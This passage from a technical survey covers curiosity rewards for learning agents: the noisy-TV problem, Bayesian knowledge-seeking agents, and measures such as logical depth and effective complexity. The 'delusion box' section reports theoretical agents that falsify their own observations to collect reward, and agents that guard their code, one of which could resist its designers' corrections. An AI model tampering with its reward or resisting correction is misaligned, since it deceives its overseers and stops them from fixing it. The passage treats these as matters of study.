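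Suppose the agent was already 99% sure of A, and B's squared error is 7.4 times as large as A's. The reward is 0.01 × ln 7.4, or 0.02, although the agent learns only about 0.015 bits. Now suppose the agent thought A and B equally likely, and B's error is 2% larger than A's. Over 1,000 observations, that difference makes the agent almost certain of A, so it learns about 1 bit. But the reward is 0.5 × ln 1.02, or 0.01, which is half the reward in the first case for about seventy times as much learning.

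The inequality also bounds the reward in the wrong direction for the noise test. It guarantees a high reward when an agent learns a lot, but ruling out a reward for noise requires an upper limit on the reward when the agent learns little. The theorem sets such a limit only when the agent learns nothing.

The program also computes a different reward from the one in the theorem. The theorem averages over every model the agent considered possible, while the program uses an error model that learns from one earlier network's mistakes on other observations. The program's reward can be negative, which is impossible for the reward in the theorem.

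A second theorem is meant to justify the error model. Hou and colleagues argue that if the agent compared its new model with a single earlier one, it could get a negative reward even though it had learned something. Their proof relies on an earlier model that fits the data better than the new one, which is impossible if the new model is the best fit, as they recommend. Real networks only come close to the best fit, so the problem can arise in practice, but the proof doesn't show how often.

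Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is hard to extend beyond Gaussian noise. The random photographs in their tests aren't Gaussian, so the evidence that LPM resists noise comes from their experiments.

### How noise gets back in

Any estimate of progress compares a newer model with an older one, so it depends on how old the older model is. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* that if the older model is too recent, the agent may give up early on things that are hard to learn. If it is too old, the agent overestimates how much it can still learn. In the coin example, while the older model still gave heads a 90% chance, each flip would earn about 0.74 bits on average, even if the newer model had learned the true odds long ago. The agent would keep flipping the coin until the older model caught up.

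Kim and colleagues use a blend of all past models as the older one. After each update, the program sets

old weights = γ × old weights + (1 − γ) × new weights

with γ = 0.9995. Once the new model has stopped changing, the gap between the two halves about every 1,400 updates, so a reward for noise fades gradually. They tested this with an agent that stood in the middle of a simulated room and could turn to watch moving spheres. Some spheres stood still, some moved back and forth or at random, and some chased each other or played peekaboo. The new reward led to faster learning than every rival, including RND and ensemble disagreement, for seven of eight kinds of lifelike behaviour. However, the agent received the exact positions of the spheres it was watching, which is much easier than learning from camera images.

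Chance variation is a problem even with a well-chosen gap. Suppose an agent's error on static averages 10 and typically varies by 2 from frame to frame. The average over 100 frames then varies by about 0.2, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.28. If the agent's error on a hard puzzle really falls by 0.1 between measurements, static will seem to offer faster progress about a third of the time. Averaging over 10,000 frames would reduce the chance differences to about 0.03, but the agent would have to watch a hundred times as much static.

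These differences cancel out over time if the agent loses as much reward when the error rises as it gains when the error falls. If the program rewards the size of every change, up or down, the agent earns about 0.23 per comparison from the static in this example, forever. Ignoring the rises causes a similar problem, which a later section examines. In a second version of his 1991 design, Schmidhuber had a network learn the average change in the world model's output, then used the size of that average as the reward. Static pushes the output up as often as down, so the average stays near zero.

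Real learning can also look like a lack of progress. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, point out that a network's error can stay flat for a long time and then suddenly drop, or rise for a while before it improves. An agent rewarded for falling errors would earn nothing during the flat stretch and lose reward during the rise, so static would be at least as rewarding as what the agent was about to learn.

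Blad and colleagues tested several rewards on an agent that chose among four groups of small photographs. In three of the groups, between half and three quarters of the label information was random noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error chose the noisiest group far too often, and its average error during training was 23% higher than if it had chosen evenly. An agent rewarded for changes in each group's average error did not have this problem and reached the same final error as even sampling, but it took longer to do so, and its choices swung back and forth.

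Their own method looks at the network's weights instead of its errors. Each observation calls for a small change to every weight, which programmers call the gradient. The program also keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and calculates

reward ∝ sum over all weights of |gradient × momentum| / scale

where the scale keeps a few weights from dominating the sum. Changes that many observations call for build up in the momentum, while those due to noise mostly cancel out.

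The researchers then used this reward in a game where the agent has to cross a chain of rooms and sees only what is in front of it. An ordinary ICM agent earned reward for turning around, because it couldn't predict what would come into view. With six rooms, it did barely better than an agent without curiosity, while the agent with the new reward still learned to reach the goal.

In the photograph test, the new reward kept the agent's choices close to even across the noise levels. But once learning had levelled off, the agent chose the group without noise slightly less often than the others. By then the momentum was close to zero for every group, while the random labels still produced large gradients, so the agent earned slightly more reward for choosing the noisy groups.

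## Does a Bayesian knowledge-seeking agent do better?

Learning Progress Monitoring and similar methods only estimate how much an agent has learned. Theorists have studied an ideal agent that measures its learning exactly. It considers every world that a computer program could describe, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and seeks only knowledge. Nobody could build this agent, but studying it shows how well a reward for learning would work without estimation errors.

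### Weighing every computable world

The design is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. Each of its hypotheses, written ν, is a complete description of a world, which gives a probability for every observation that could follow the agent's actions. The agent starts by giving each hypothesis the weight

w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Every extra bit of description halves the weight, so a world that takes 10 more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The agent's own prediction, ξ, is the weighted average of what all the hypotheses predict. After each observation, it updates every weight:

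new weight = old weight × ν(observation) / ξ(observation)

A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the observation better than the average did, and drops to zero if it ruled the observation out.

AIXI uses these beliefs to collect reward, and it can decide too early that its current behaviour is good enough and stop exploring. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces the reward with the goal of exploring the world completely, so the agent needs no teacher.

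### Entropy or information

Orseau's agent is entropy-seeking. It prefers whatever it finds hardest to predict. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced an information-seeking agent, which prefers whatever will change its weights the most. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define the value of a plan for each agent. In slightly simplified notation:

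entropy-seeking value = −Σ ξ(future) log₂ ξ(future)

information-seeking value = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(future) log₂ [ν(future) / ξ(future)]

A "future" is a sequence of observations that could follow from the plan, up to the end of the agent's lifetime. The first formula sums over all futures, and the second sums over all hypotheses and futures. The second formula gives the expected information gain, which Hou and colleagues tried to link to their own reward. This gain equals the entropy-seeking value minus the average randomness that the hypotheses predict.

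Suppose a sealed box holds either a red ball or a blue one, and the agent gives each hypothesis a weight of 1/2. The agent also has a fair coin and a fair ten-sided die. At each step, it can look in the box, flip the coin or roll the die.

| Action | Entropy-seeking value | Information-seeking value |
|---|---|---|
| Look in the box for the first time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Look again | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the coin | 1 bit | 0 |
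| Roll the die | 3.32 bits | 0 |

Both hypotheses give heads a probability of 1/2, so after heads the weight of "red" is 0.5 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.5, the same as before. Flipping the coin doesn't shift weight between hypotheses that agree about it. An entropy-seeker with ten steps left gets 33.2 bits if it rolls the die at every step and 30.9 if it uses one step to look in the box, so it never looks. The information-seeker looks as soon as it can. It would also press the right button on the two-button machine described earlier, provided it knew which button was connected to the coin.

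A coin flip does give the agent information when its hypotheses disagree about the coin. If the agent thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, the first flip gives it about 0.31 bits of information on average. A single tail shows that the coin is fair, while ten heads in a row raise the agent's probability that it has two heads to 99.9%.

The total reward for such discoveries can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. An agent that starts with 100 equally likely hypotheses can earn at most log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, over its lifetime. The ideal agent has no such limit, because its uncertainty over infinitely many worlds is infinite. Some of those worlds contain a fixed list of coin flips that only looks random, so early flips shift the agent's beliefs slightly even if the coin is fair. These shifts shrink towards zero, and Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent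 doesn't treat noise as information.

### Hooked on noise

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents small versions of these agents that run in a web browser. The agents explored a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, sensing only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile hid a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The agents planned six steps ahead, simulating 600 futures for each move.

In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", Aslanides placed a tile that produced random observations from a large set next to the starting position. Two entropy-seeking agents, Shannon (with reward −log ξ(observation)) and Square (with reward −ξ(observation)), stayed to watch the noise instead of exploring. The information-seeker explored normally.

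Aslanides gives exact scores, with standard deviations, for a milder test in which the dispenser was the only source of randomness. Each score is the percentage of reachable tiles that an agent visited in 200 moves, averaged over 50 runs.

| Agent | Knows the maze, not the dispenser's location | Has to learn about each tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
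| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

In the first column, finding the dispenser leaves nothing else to learn. The information-seeker then wanders at random because every move has zero value, while the entropy-seekers stay at the dispenser because its output is the only thing they can't predict. In the second column, finding the dispenser doesn't reveal what the other tiles contain, so the information-seeker keeps exploring. Shannon's low score there is partly due to noise and partly due to the planning method, which needs to know the largest possible reward even though −log ξ has no maximum.

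The entropy-seekers in the first column also collected more from the dispenser than an agent trying to maximise payouts. Aslanides couldn't explain this, and thought a bug was possible but unlikely. The information-seeker ignored the payouts. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows it finding the dispenser early in one run and moving on to explore the rest of the maze.

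### The delusion box

An agent might also earn reward without learning anything if it falsifies its own observations. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world. With each action, the agent can send the box a program. The box runs this program on the incoming observation and passes the result to the agent. If the program always outputs a blank image, the agent sees a blank image whatever is happening outside.

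Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn and plan in the same way but want different things.

| Agent | What it wants | Does it rely on the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal, which is part of its observations | Yes, it sets the signal to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, as soon as possible | Yes, it forges the observations |
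| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Yes, it makes the box output something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible worlds as it can | No |

An agent can have a strong incentive to use the box even when it isn't sure the box exists. If the highest possible reward is 1 per step and honest behaviour earns r on average, the reward-seeker turns to the box by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r = 0.5. For the goal-seeker, each step of delay halves the value of success. If the honest route takes 20 steps and a forgery takes 5, a 1 in 2¹⁵ chance (about 1 in 33,000) that the box exists is enough for it to choose the forgery.

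The knowledge-seeker's reward is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total initial weight of the worlds that fit its history h. Suppose it starts with eight equally likely worlds, each containing a delusion box, so its reward is −1. If it tells the box to output a blank image, it would see a blank image in all eight worlds, so the observation rules out none of them and the reward stays at −1. If it looks at the real world instead, and each observation rules out half of the remaining worlds, the reward rises to −1/8 after three observations. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that the agent can't put new knowledge into the world because it already knows what it would put there.

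This knowledge-seeker is an entropy-seeker, and the argument assumes a world without randomness. Orseau said in the same interview that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever, which could well be called "self-delusion". The information-seeker gains nothing from the box even in a noisy world. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing an observation can't add information about its source, so the box can't pass on more information about the outside world than it receives.

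Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with supporting arguments, not theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker applies to a version that already knows the true world when it plans, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also assume at this stage that nothing can change the agent's code.

The strongest assumption is that the agent is an exact Bayesian learner, which instantly knows what any program will output. A real agent could send the box a cryptographic random-number generator and be unable to predict its output, even though the agent supplied the program. If the agent were rewarded for surprise, it could delude itself after all.

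### When the world can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. A reward-seeker with a delusion box can collect the maximum reward at every step, but only while its original code keeps running. In a simplified case, where the only possible change turns the agent into a program that always gets zero reward, they argue that its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that cares only about survival.

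The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker also become concerned with survival, but to use the box they have to replace their real observations, which leaves them blind to threats. The goal-seeker might first try to reach a safe state by hiding, negotiating or "eliminating threats".

Survival alone doesn't satisfy the knowledge-seeker, because an agent can stay intact without learning anything. But it still has to prevent changes to its code to keep choosing actions intelligently. Ring and Orseau expect it to be more timid than before, and conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

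The agent's resistance to delusion keeps it interested in the real world, but doesn't guarantee that its effects there would be harmless. A knowledge-seeker that protects its own code could resist its designers' attempts to correct it, and unlike the other three agents, it can't satisfy itself with forged observations.

Orseau and colleagues also prove that the information-seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But it can only avoid traps it has some reason to expect. A later section covers a proof that if a world contains ways for an agent to be destroyed, sufficiently thorough exploration will destroy it.

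### What the ideal costs

No computer can run the ideal agent exactly, because its weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approach a nearly optimal policy by improving its answer indefinitely, but it can't detect when the answer is good enough. They prove only a weaker result for an exactly optimal policy, and finding one may require a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop.

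Small versions also take a lot of computation. Aslanides and colleagues calculate that a 6-by-6 grid in which each tile is one of two types has 2³⁶, or about 70 billion, possible layouts. Their program therefore considered only the dispenser's location or modelled each tile separately. Even then, Aslanides had to replace the tile-by-tile model's exact uncertainty with a substitute that was easier to compute.

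The agent's behaviour also depends on its prior, the initial weight it gives each hypothesis. Changing the programming language that defines simplicity can change a hypothesis's length by, say, 20 bits, and so its weight by a factor of about a million. Opening the box with the ball is expected to yield 1 bit of information if the agent considers red and blue equally likely, but only about 0.00002 bits if it puts the odds at a million to one. In the second case, the agent would investigate almost any other question first, even if its confidence was misplaced.

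Leike and Hutter describe another problem with the prior. Some programs stop producing observations, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. In their example, one action would reveal which of two worlds the agent is in, but has only a 10% chance of producing any observation. Another action teaches the agent nothing, but has a 50% chance of producing one. An entropy-seeker values the first at 0.43 bits and the second at 0.5 bits, so it chooses the second. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this, making the first action worth 1 bit and the second worth nothing.

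The horizon also matters. Leike and Hutter give their agents a finite lifetime, and a discovery that would come after it has no value. The agents in the maze looked only six steps ahead, so they couldn't plan a longer trip to learn something. Aslanides and colleagues note that planning much further ahead took too much computation.

A designer who also wants a task done can have the agent seek information only part of the time. Lattimore's BayesExp agent normally pursues reward, but explores for a while whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Once the agent knows a signal is static, that signal can't trigger exploration. However, the agent measures expected information only in bits, so learning where the dispenser is counts no more than learning an equally uncertain but useless fact.

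## Can logical depth and effective complexity separate structure from noise?

An information-seeking agent needs a list of possible worlds, with a starting weight for each, before it can tell learning from noise. Logical depth and effective complexity don't need this list because they score an object without reference to any learner. Both give low scores to a million zeros and to a million coin flips, as a measure of structure should, but they score many objects between these extremes differently.

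### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in 1988 to measure how much computation an object's history must have involved. He treats the shortest program that prints an object as its most plausible explanation, so the program's running time is the length of the object's most plausible history. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett gives the example of a fossil, which is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. An old rock may have little logical depth, even if its isotopes show that it is ancient, if its history was so uneventful that a computer could simulate it quickly.

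The running time of the very shortest program is an unreliable guide, however. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 500 bits and takes a trillion steps, while a program of 510 bits prints the same string in a million steps. The two explanations are almost equally good, but one history is a million times as long as the other. The definition therefore includes a tolerance, which Bennett calls the significance. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, use this version:

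depth of x at tolerance z = running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most z bits longer than the shortest one

In the example, the depth is a trillion steps if z is 5 and a million if z is 10.

Under Bennett's own definition, as stated in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. He regards those s bits as ad hoc assumptions. With 20 bits of significance, anyone who claims that the object arose in fewer than d steps has to accept a coincidence about as unlikely as tossing 20 tails in a row.

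A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them almost at once. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program in effect just prints the whole record, which is fast too. A slow program could produce the same flips, but it would be no better as an explanation.

### Why depth grows slowly

Depth obeys Bennett's slow growth law. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

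The deterministic half has a short proof. Suppose a 30-bit program quickly turns x into y, and y is deep with 100 bits of significance. Attaching the 30-bit program to any fast program for x gives a fast program for y, which must be compressible by at least 100 bits. The attached part can account for only about 30 of those bits, so every fast program for x must be compressible by about 70, which means x was already deep.

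Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient, which won't turn into a bacterial culture in any reasonable time unless a bacterium is added. A single bacterium is enough to make this happen quickly. The law still holds because the first bacterium was already deep, the others are copies, and copying a deep object adds almost nothing to its depth.

He rejects a rival measure, the information shared by distant parts of an object, because it can grow too fast. For example, pulverising a piece of glass with a hammer produces fragments whose matching surfaces share a great deal of information, although nothing interesting has happened. Unlike a reward for depth, a reward for shared information would give an agent credit for smashing the glass.

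The law does allow two shallow objects to form a deep pair. For example, a deep string x and an equally long string r of coin flips determine a third string y, which has a 0 wherever x and r agree and a 1 wherever they differ. Both r and y look like coin flips, so each is shallow. But anyone who has both can quickly recover x, so together they are deep. An agent that scored its observations one at a time would miss the pair's depth.

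### Effective complexity and sophistication

In a 1996 paper, the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd defined effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. To separate regularities from random details, they describe the object in two parts. The first is a model that gives a probability for every possible string. The second picks out the actual string from those the model makes likely.

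Ay and colleagues turn this into an exact definition. For a model E, they write K(E) for the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities and H(E) for its entropy, the amount of random detail it leaves open. A good model of a string x has to meet two conditions:

1. The string is typical of the model, so its probability isn't much below 2^−H(E).
2. The two parts together are almost as short as the shortest description of x, so K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ.

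The effective complexity of x is then K(E) for the simplest good model E. The number Δ is a tolerance, like z in the definition of depth.

A record of a million flips of the bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a shortest description of about 469,000 bits. There are three candidate models for the record.

| Model | Length of the model | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any million flips | about 30 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,030 bits |
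| A million flips, 90% heads | about 40 bits | 469,000 bits | 469,040 bits |
| Exactly this record | about 469,000 bits | 0 | 469,000 bits |

With a tolerance of 100 bits, the first model fails because its total is far too high. The other two pass, and the second is much simpler than the third, so the effective complexity is about 40 bits. Those bits describe the number of flips and the bias of the coin, which is everything about such a record except its random details.

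If the coin is fair, "any million flips" becomes a good model, because no description of the record is much shorter than a million bits. The effective complexity falls to about 30 bits, since those few words describe everything regular about the flips. Ay and colleagues prove that incompressible strings in general have low effective complexity, at most log₂ n plus a much smaller term for a string of n bits.

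Sophistication is an older measure built on the same two-part description. Andrei Kolmogorov suggested the idea in the 1970s, and Moshe Koppel gave sophistication its name in 1988. In its most common form, the model is a finite set S of strings that includes x:

sophistication of x = smallest K(S) such that K(S) + log₂(size of S) ≤ K(x) + c

Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, reviews evidence that using a probability distribution as the model instead of a set gives essentially the same result. So do other ways of choosing the model, such as preferring the set with the fewest members or the one in which x is most typical.

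### Five strings and their scores

The next table compares the measures on five strings of about a million bits each. It leaves out fixed overheads, which depend on the programming language.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | About 30 bits | Low | At most about 30 bits |
| Fair coin flips | About 1,000,000 bits | Low | About 30 bits |
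| Binary digits of π | Length of a short program | Moderate, possibly high | At most the same short length |
| Cellular automaton after a long run | Length of a short program | Probably high | At most the same short length |
| Table of which programs halt | About 30 bits | Outgrows every computable function as the table grows | At most about 30 bits |

A fairly short program can print the first million binary digits of π in seconds on an ordinary computer. Later stretches may be deeper. Bennett points out that the second million digits look random and that the obvious short program has to calculate the first million and throw them away. But nobody has proved that the second million are deep, because nobody has ruled out a short program that skips straight to them.

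A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change colour according to a simple rule. Bennett uses a single row of black and white cells. If exactly two of a cell's four nearest neighbours (two on each side) are black, its next colour is the opposite of its previous one. Otherwise it is the same as its previous one. Starting from a repeating pattern with one defect, the row develops a growing and increasingly complicated wake. A short program can produce the result from the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps, but it has to compute every step, so the logical depth at first increases with the length of the run.

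If the automaton runs long enough, its state becomes shallow again. With 100 cells, two successive rows hold 200 bits, so the automaton can pass through up to 2²⁰⁰ states before it repeats. A typical step count of that size takes about 200 bits to write down, so a program that prints the two rows directly is about as short as one that simulates the automaton, and far faster. The final state then no longer contains evidence of its long history. Even the early rise in depth is hard to establish, because an open question about time and memory in computing prevents anyone from exhibiting a system that provably generates depth beyond a polynomial in the space it uses.

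The last string is a table of which programs eventually halt. It has one entry for each of the 1,048,575 strings of at most 19 bits, with a 1 if the string is a program that halts and a 0 otherwise. Bédard explains how to compress such a table. Someone who knows how many of the programs halt, a number of at most 20 bits, can run them all in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. Storing this number and the length limit of 19 takes about 30 bits.

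The method has to wait for the slowest program that halts, and no computable function limits that wait for tables of every size. If one did, we could run each program up to the limit and know that any still running would never halt. Alan Turing proved that no method can decide whether a program halts for all programs. A program that prints the table directly is fast but takes a million bits, so it is a far worse explanation than the short, slow program.

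The same information also exists in a shallow form. Omega is the probability that a computer halts when its program is chosen by coin flips. The first 19 binary digits of Omega are enough to reconstruct the table, but they are incompressible, so Bennett counts Omega as shallow. Depth depends on the work already contained in an object, and anyone using Omega must still do all the work of reconstructing the table.

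Effective complexity hardly distinguishes the table from the coin flips. A string's effective complexity can't exceed its Kolmogorov complexity by more than Δ, so every string with a very short program has low effective complexity, however long the program runs. Logical depth has no such limit, so even a short string can be evidence of a very long computation.

### When effective complexity implies enormous depth

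A string has high effective complexity only if its shortest description is long and mostly describes regularities. Ay and colleagues prove that for every length n, at least one string has an effective complexity close to n. They then prove that these strings have extraordinarily large logical depth.

Suppose the shortest program for x has C bits. The theorem's threshold is roughly the number of bits needed to write down C, plus some constants. If C is 500,000, that is about 30 bits plus overhead. If x has effective complexity above this threshold, its depth exceeds f(C), where f can be any increasing computable function with a short description, such as a tower of powers of C that is C levels high. The theorem also requires a large enough tolerance Δ and a technical condition that most strings meet. Ay and colleagues compare the jump in depth to a phase transition. Coin flips fall just below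 the threshold, so they can be shallow.

The proof is by contrapositive. Suppose some program of nearly minimal length prints x within f(C) steps. A short program can describe the set of all strings that programs of about C bits print within that time, because it needs only C, the tolerance, and f. The set has about 2^C members, so picking out x takes about C more bits. Together, the two parts are almost as short as the shortest description of x, so the set is a good model of x, and the effective complexity of x can't be much more than the length of the set's description.

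This argument is a problem for applying effective complexity to ordinary objects. Earlier, we compared a novel with a string of half a million zeros and half a million coin flips. The novel and the string each compress to about 500,000 bits. Let f(C) be 2^C. If some nearly minimal program prints the novel in fewer than 2^500,000 steps, then the catch-all set from the proof is a good model of the novel. The novel's grammar, characters and plot then go in the second part of the description, along with its random details, and its effective complexity is as low as the string's.

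A novel could be an exception only if every nearly minimal program for it took longer than 2^500,000 steps, far more than any physical process could carry out. Logical depth might still distinguish the two strings, because the zeros and coin flips are shallow, while the shortest program for the novel may simulate a long history of language and culture.

The connection between the measures also shows where effective complexity fails to distinguish histories of very different lengths. The busy beaver function gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2017) uses this function to link the two measures. Bédard describes them as equivalent once we convert depth from steps to bits by asking how long a program must be to run for that many steps before halting. This conversion nearly removes ordinary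 differences in depth. A program needs only a few dozen bits, plus overhead, to count to a quadrillion, so histories of a million steps and of a quadrillion steps receive nearly the same score.

One reply is to restrict the models. Ay and colleagues describe a scientist who accepts only models that predict a value of about 1/137 for the fine-structure constant, a basic constant of physics. This restriction raises the effective complexity of the data. However, the theorem also covers restrictions that a program can check, provided that x satisfies them and that mixtures of acceptable models are also acceptable. The threshold then rises only by about the length of the checking program. The score of an ordinary object can therefore increase by roughly the amount of information the scientist wrote into the restriction.

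The restrictions also make the measure depend on the person using it. *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (2022) argues that a string's effective complexity isn't uniquely determined and that, for real data, it depends on the investigators' cognitive and practical interests. This is a weakness in a measure meant to describe nature, but a designer might want an agent's curiosity to depend on people's interests.

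Another reply is to limit the model's computing time. A program that lists the catch-all set would have to run about 2^500,000 other programs, which a time limit rules out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a measure of this kind, complextropy, which Bennett describes as roughly the length of the smallest program that efficiently generates a distribution in which no efficient test can recognise x as unusual. The measure of learnable structure by Finzi and colleagues also accounts for the observer's limited computing power. Under such a limit, the grammar of the novel can count as structure again, because a model that includes the grammar saves bits that a fast model without it can't.

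### Incomputability, machines and tolerances

No program can compute any of these measures for every string. According to Bennett, proving that a deep object is deep takes exponential effort, and proving that a shallow object is shallow is impossible. A proof of shallowness would have to rule out an undiscovered program that is much shorter but slower.

Sophistication is at least as hard to compute. *Algorithmic Statistics* reports that a method for finding the smallest adequate model of every string would solve the halting problem. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) explains that even an approximation requires two linked searches, one for a model and one for a way to specify the string given that model. An ordinary file compressor gives a total length but doesn't divide it into structure and noise.

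Bennett replies that we can prove what a process tends to produce even when we can't prove anything similar about a particular output. For example, we can prove that coin tossing almost always produces random strings, although nobody can prove that a particular long string is random. Similarly, if certain cryptographic functions exist, we can prove that some processes produce deep objects. *Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) offers a second reply by defining depth for finite-state machines and for programs with a polynomial time limit. In both versions, trivial and random infinite sequences are shallow, and a slow growth law still holds. However, these theorems are about infinite sequences, and a camera agent would need a score for each short recording.

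The choice of reference machine affects logical depth more than it affects Kolmogorov complexity, which changes by at most a fixed number of bits. Bennett gives an example in which one machine needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t, so a million steps on one become about a trillion on the other. Changing the machine can even change which of two objects is deeper, since the slowdown needn't be the same for every program.

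Effective complexity changes only by a fixed number of bits, but that number may be large compared with the effective complexity itself. An overhead of 500 bits hardly matters when a novel's Kolmogorov complexity is 500,000 bits. But if the novel's effective complexity is about 30 bits, the same overhead is far larger than the quantity being measured.

The tolerance also matters, because for some strings one extra bit of tolerance reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of the string's length. Effective complexity can also collapse as the tolerance grows. With a tolerance of 600,000 bits, "any million flips" would count as a good model of the bent coin's record, and the description would no longer include the coin's bias. Ay and colleagues observe that every string becomes simple if Δ is large enough, and that a string may have no good model if Δ is too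 small.

*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* shows that sophistication can be unstable under even a constant change in the tolerance. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed a repair in 2009, which they call coarse sophistication. As *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) explains, it adds the tolerance to the score as a penalty:

coarse sophistication of x = smallest value of (sophistication of x at tolerance c) + c, over all c

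Suppose a string's sophistication is 5,000 bits at a tolerance of 10 and 100 bits at a tolerance of 20. If no other tolerance gives a smaller sum, the coarse sophistication is 100 + 20 = 120 bits, and nobody has to choose a tolerance in advance. Coarse sophistication is no easier to compute, though. Bauwens proves that no program can approximate it for all strings by repeatedly improving an estimate from above or below, even with a very large margin of error.

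A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a model. If any program can be a model, including programs that never finish on some inputs, then the universal computer is a model too. It has a fixed, short description, and it can produce any string from that string's shortest program. *Algorithmic Statistics* reports that sophistication is about zero for all data under this definition. Vitányi concludes in *Meaningful Information* that a class containing such a universal model can't separate meaningful information from accidental information.

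Theorists rule out the universal model, which would give everything a score of zero, by allowing only finite sets, computable probability distributions or programs that always halt. But the catch-all set in the proof by Ay and colleagues is finite and works almost like a universal computer with a time limit. The restrictions therefore still allow models that leave an ordinary object's structure in the second part of the description.

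### Paying an agent for depth

Suppose we could calculate logical depth and rewarded an agent at each step for the depth of whatever it was looking at. Static alone would give almost no reward, so the agent would have little reason to keep watching a noisy TV. But the reward would continue after the agent had learned everything it could. If a photograph of a fossil gave 50 points per step and every other sight gave less, the agent would do best by looking at the photograph forever, even if it learned nothing from it.

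An agent rewarded for logical depth can still spend most of its attention on noise without losing reward, as long as something deep is also in view. Bennett notes that padding an object with random digits barely changes its depth. A screen of static with the fossil in one corner is therefore about as deep as the fossil alone, and the agent has no reason to prefer a clear view. Bennett regards this robustness as an advantage because it lets a damaged or diluted object keep the evidence of its history.

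Effective complexity also stays constant while the agent learns, which is a basic problem for a reward. The version with no limit on computing time would give nearly the same low score to almost everything the agent is likely to see.

We could instead base the reward on an object's depth relative to the agent's memory. In Bennett's terms, y is deep relative to x if every nearly minimal program that computes y from x runs slowly. Once the agent has stored the photograph, a short program can quickly copy it from memory, so a second look brings no reward and the agent has no reason to stare. However, the agent would receive the full reward for saving the picture, whether or not it had understood anything in it.

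No program can compute these measures exactly, so nobody has trained an agent on their exact values, and none of the work here trains one on an approximation. Ay and colleagues prove theorems about strings, as does Bédard, and Bennett discusses physical systems. Herrmann and Schmidhuber run experiments on the outputs of small computing systems. How an agent rewarded for depth would behave is therefore a theoretical question, and the slow growth law answers only part of it. Under that law, producing new depth takes a lot of computation, but the computation isn't necessarily harmless. A later section considers what an agent might build to produce depth.

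### From depth to compression progress

A related quantity, computational depth, connects an object's depth to what a learner can gain from it. Write Kᵗ(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Then

computational depth of x at time t = Kᵗ(x) − K(x)

Computational depth is the number of bits that could still be saved by computing beyond a fixed time limit. Bennett's logical depth instead measures how much time it takes to save a given number of bits.

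Suppose the shortest program that produces a particular string of a million digits is 1,000 bits long and runs for a billion steps, while a 400,000-bit program produces the same string in ten million steps. If only two million steps are allowed, neither program can finish, so the only option is to print the digits directly.

| Computing time | Shortest program that finishes | Computational depth |
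|---|---|---|
| 2 million steps | 1,000,000 bits | 999,000 bits |
| 10 million steps | 400,000 bits | 399,000 bits |
| 1 billion steps | 1,000 bits | 0 |

A learner that finds these programs one after the other makes compression progress of 600,000 bits and then 399,000. The total is 999,000, exactly the computational depth at the start. Each gain reduces the computational depth by the same amount, so no further progress is possible once the depth reaches zero. A million coin flips have a computational depth of about zero once the computer has time to print them, so the learner never makes progress on them.

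Depth is therefore more useful as a guide than as a direct reward. An agent rewarded for compression progress could use computational depth to find where progress remains, and it would lose interest in the fossil as its description improved. Herrmann and Schmidhuber similarly describe deep objects as those whose shortest available description keeps getting much shorter with more computing time, even when the computer already has a great deal of it.

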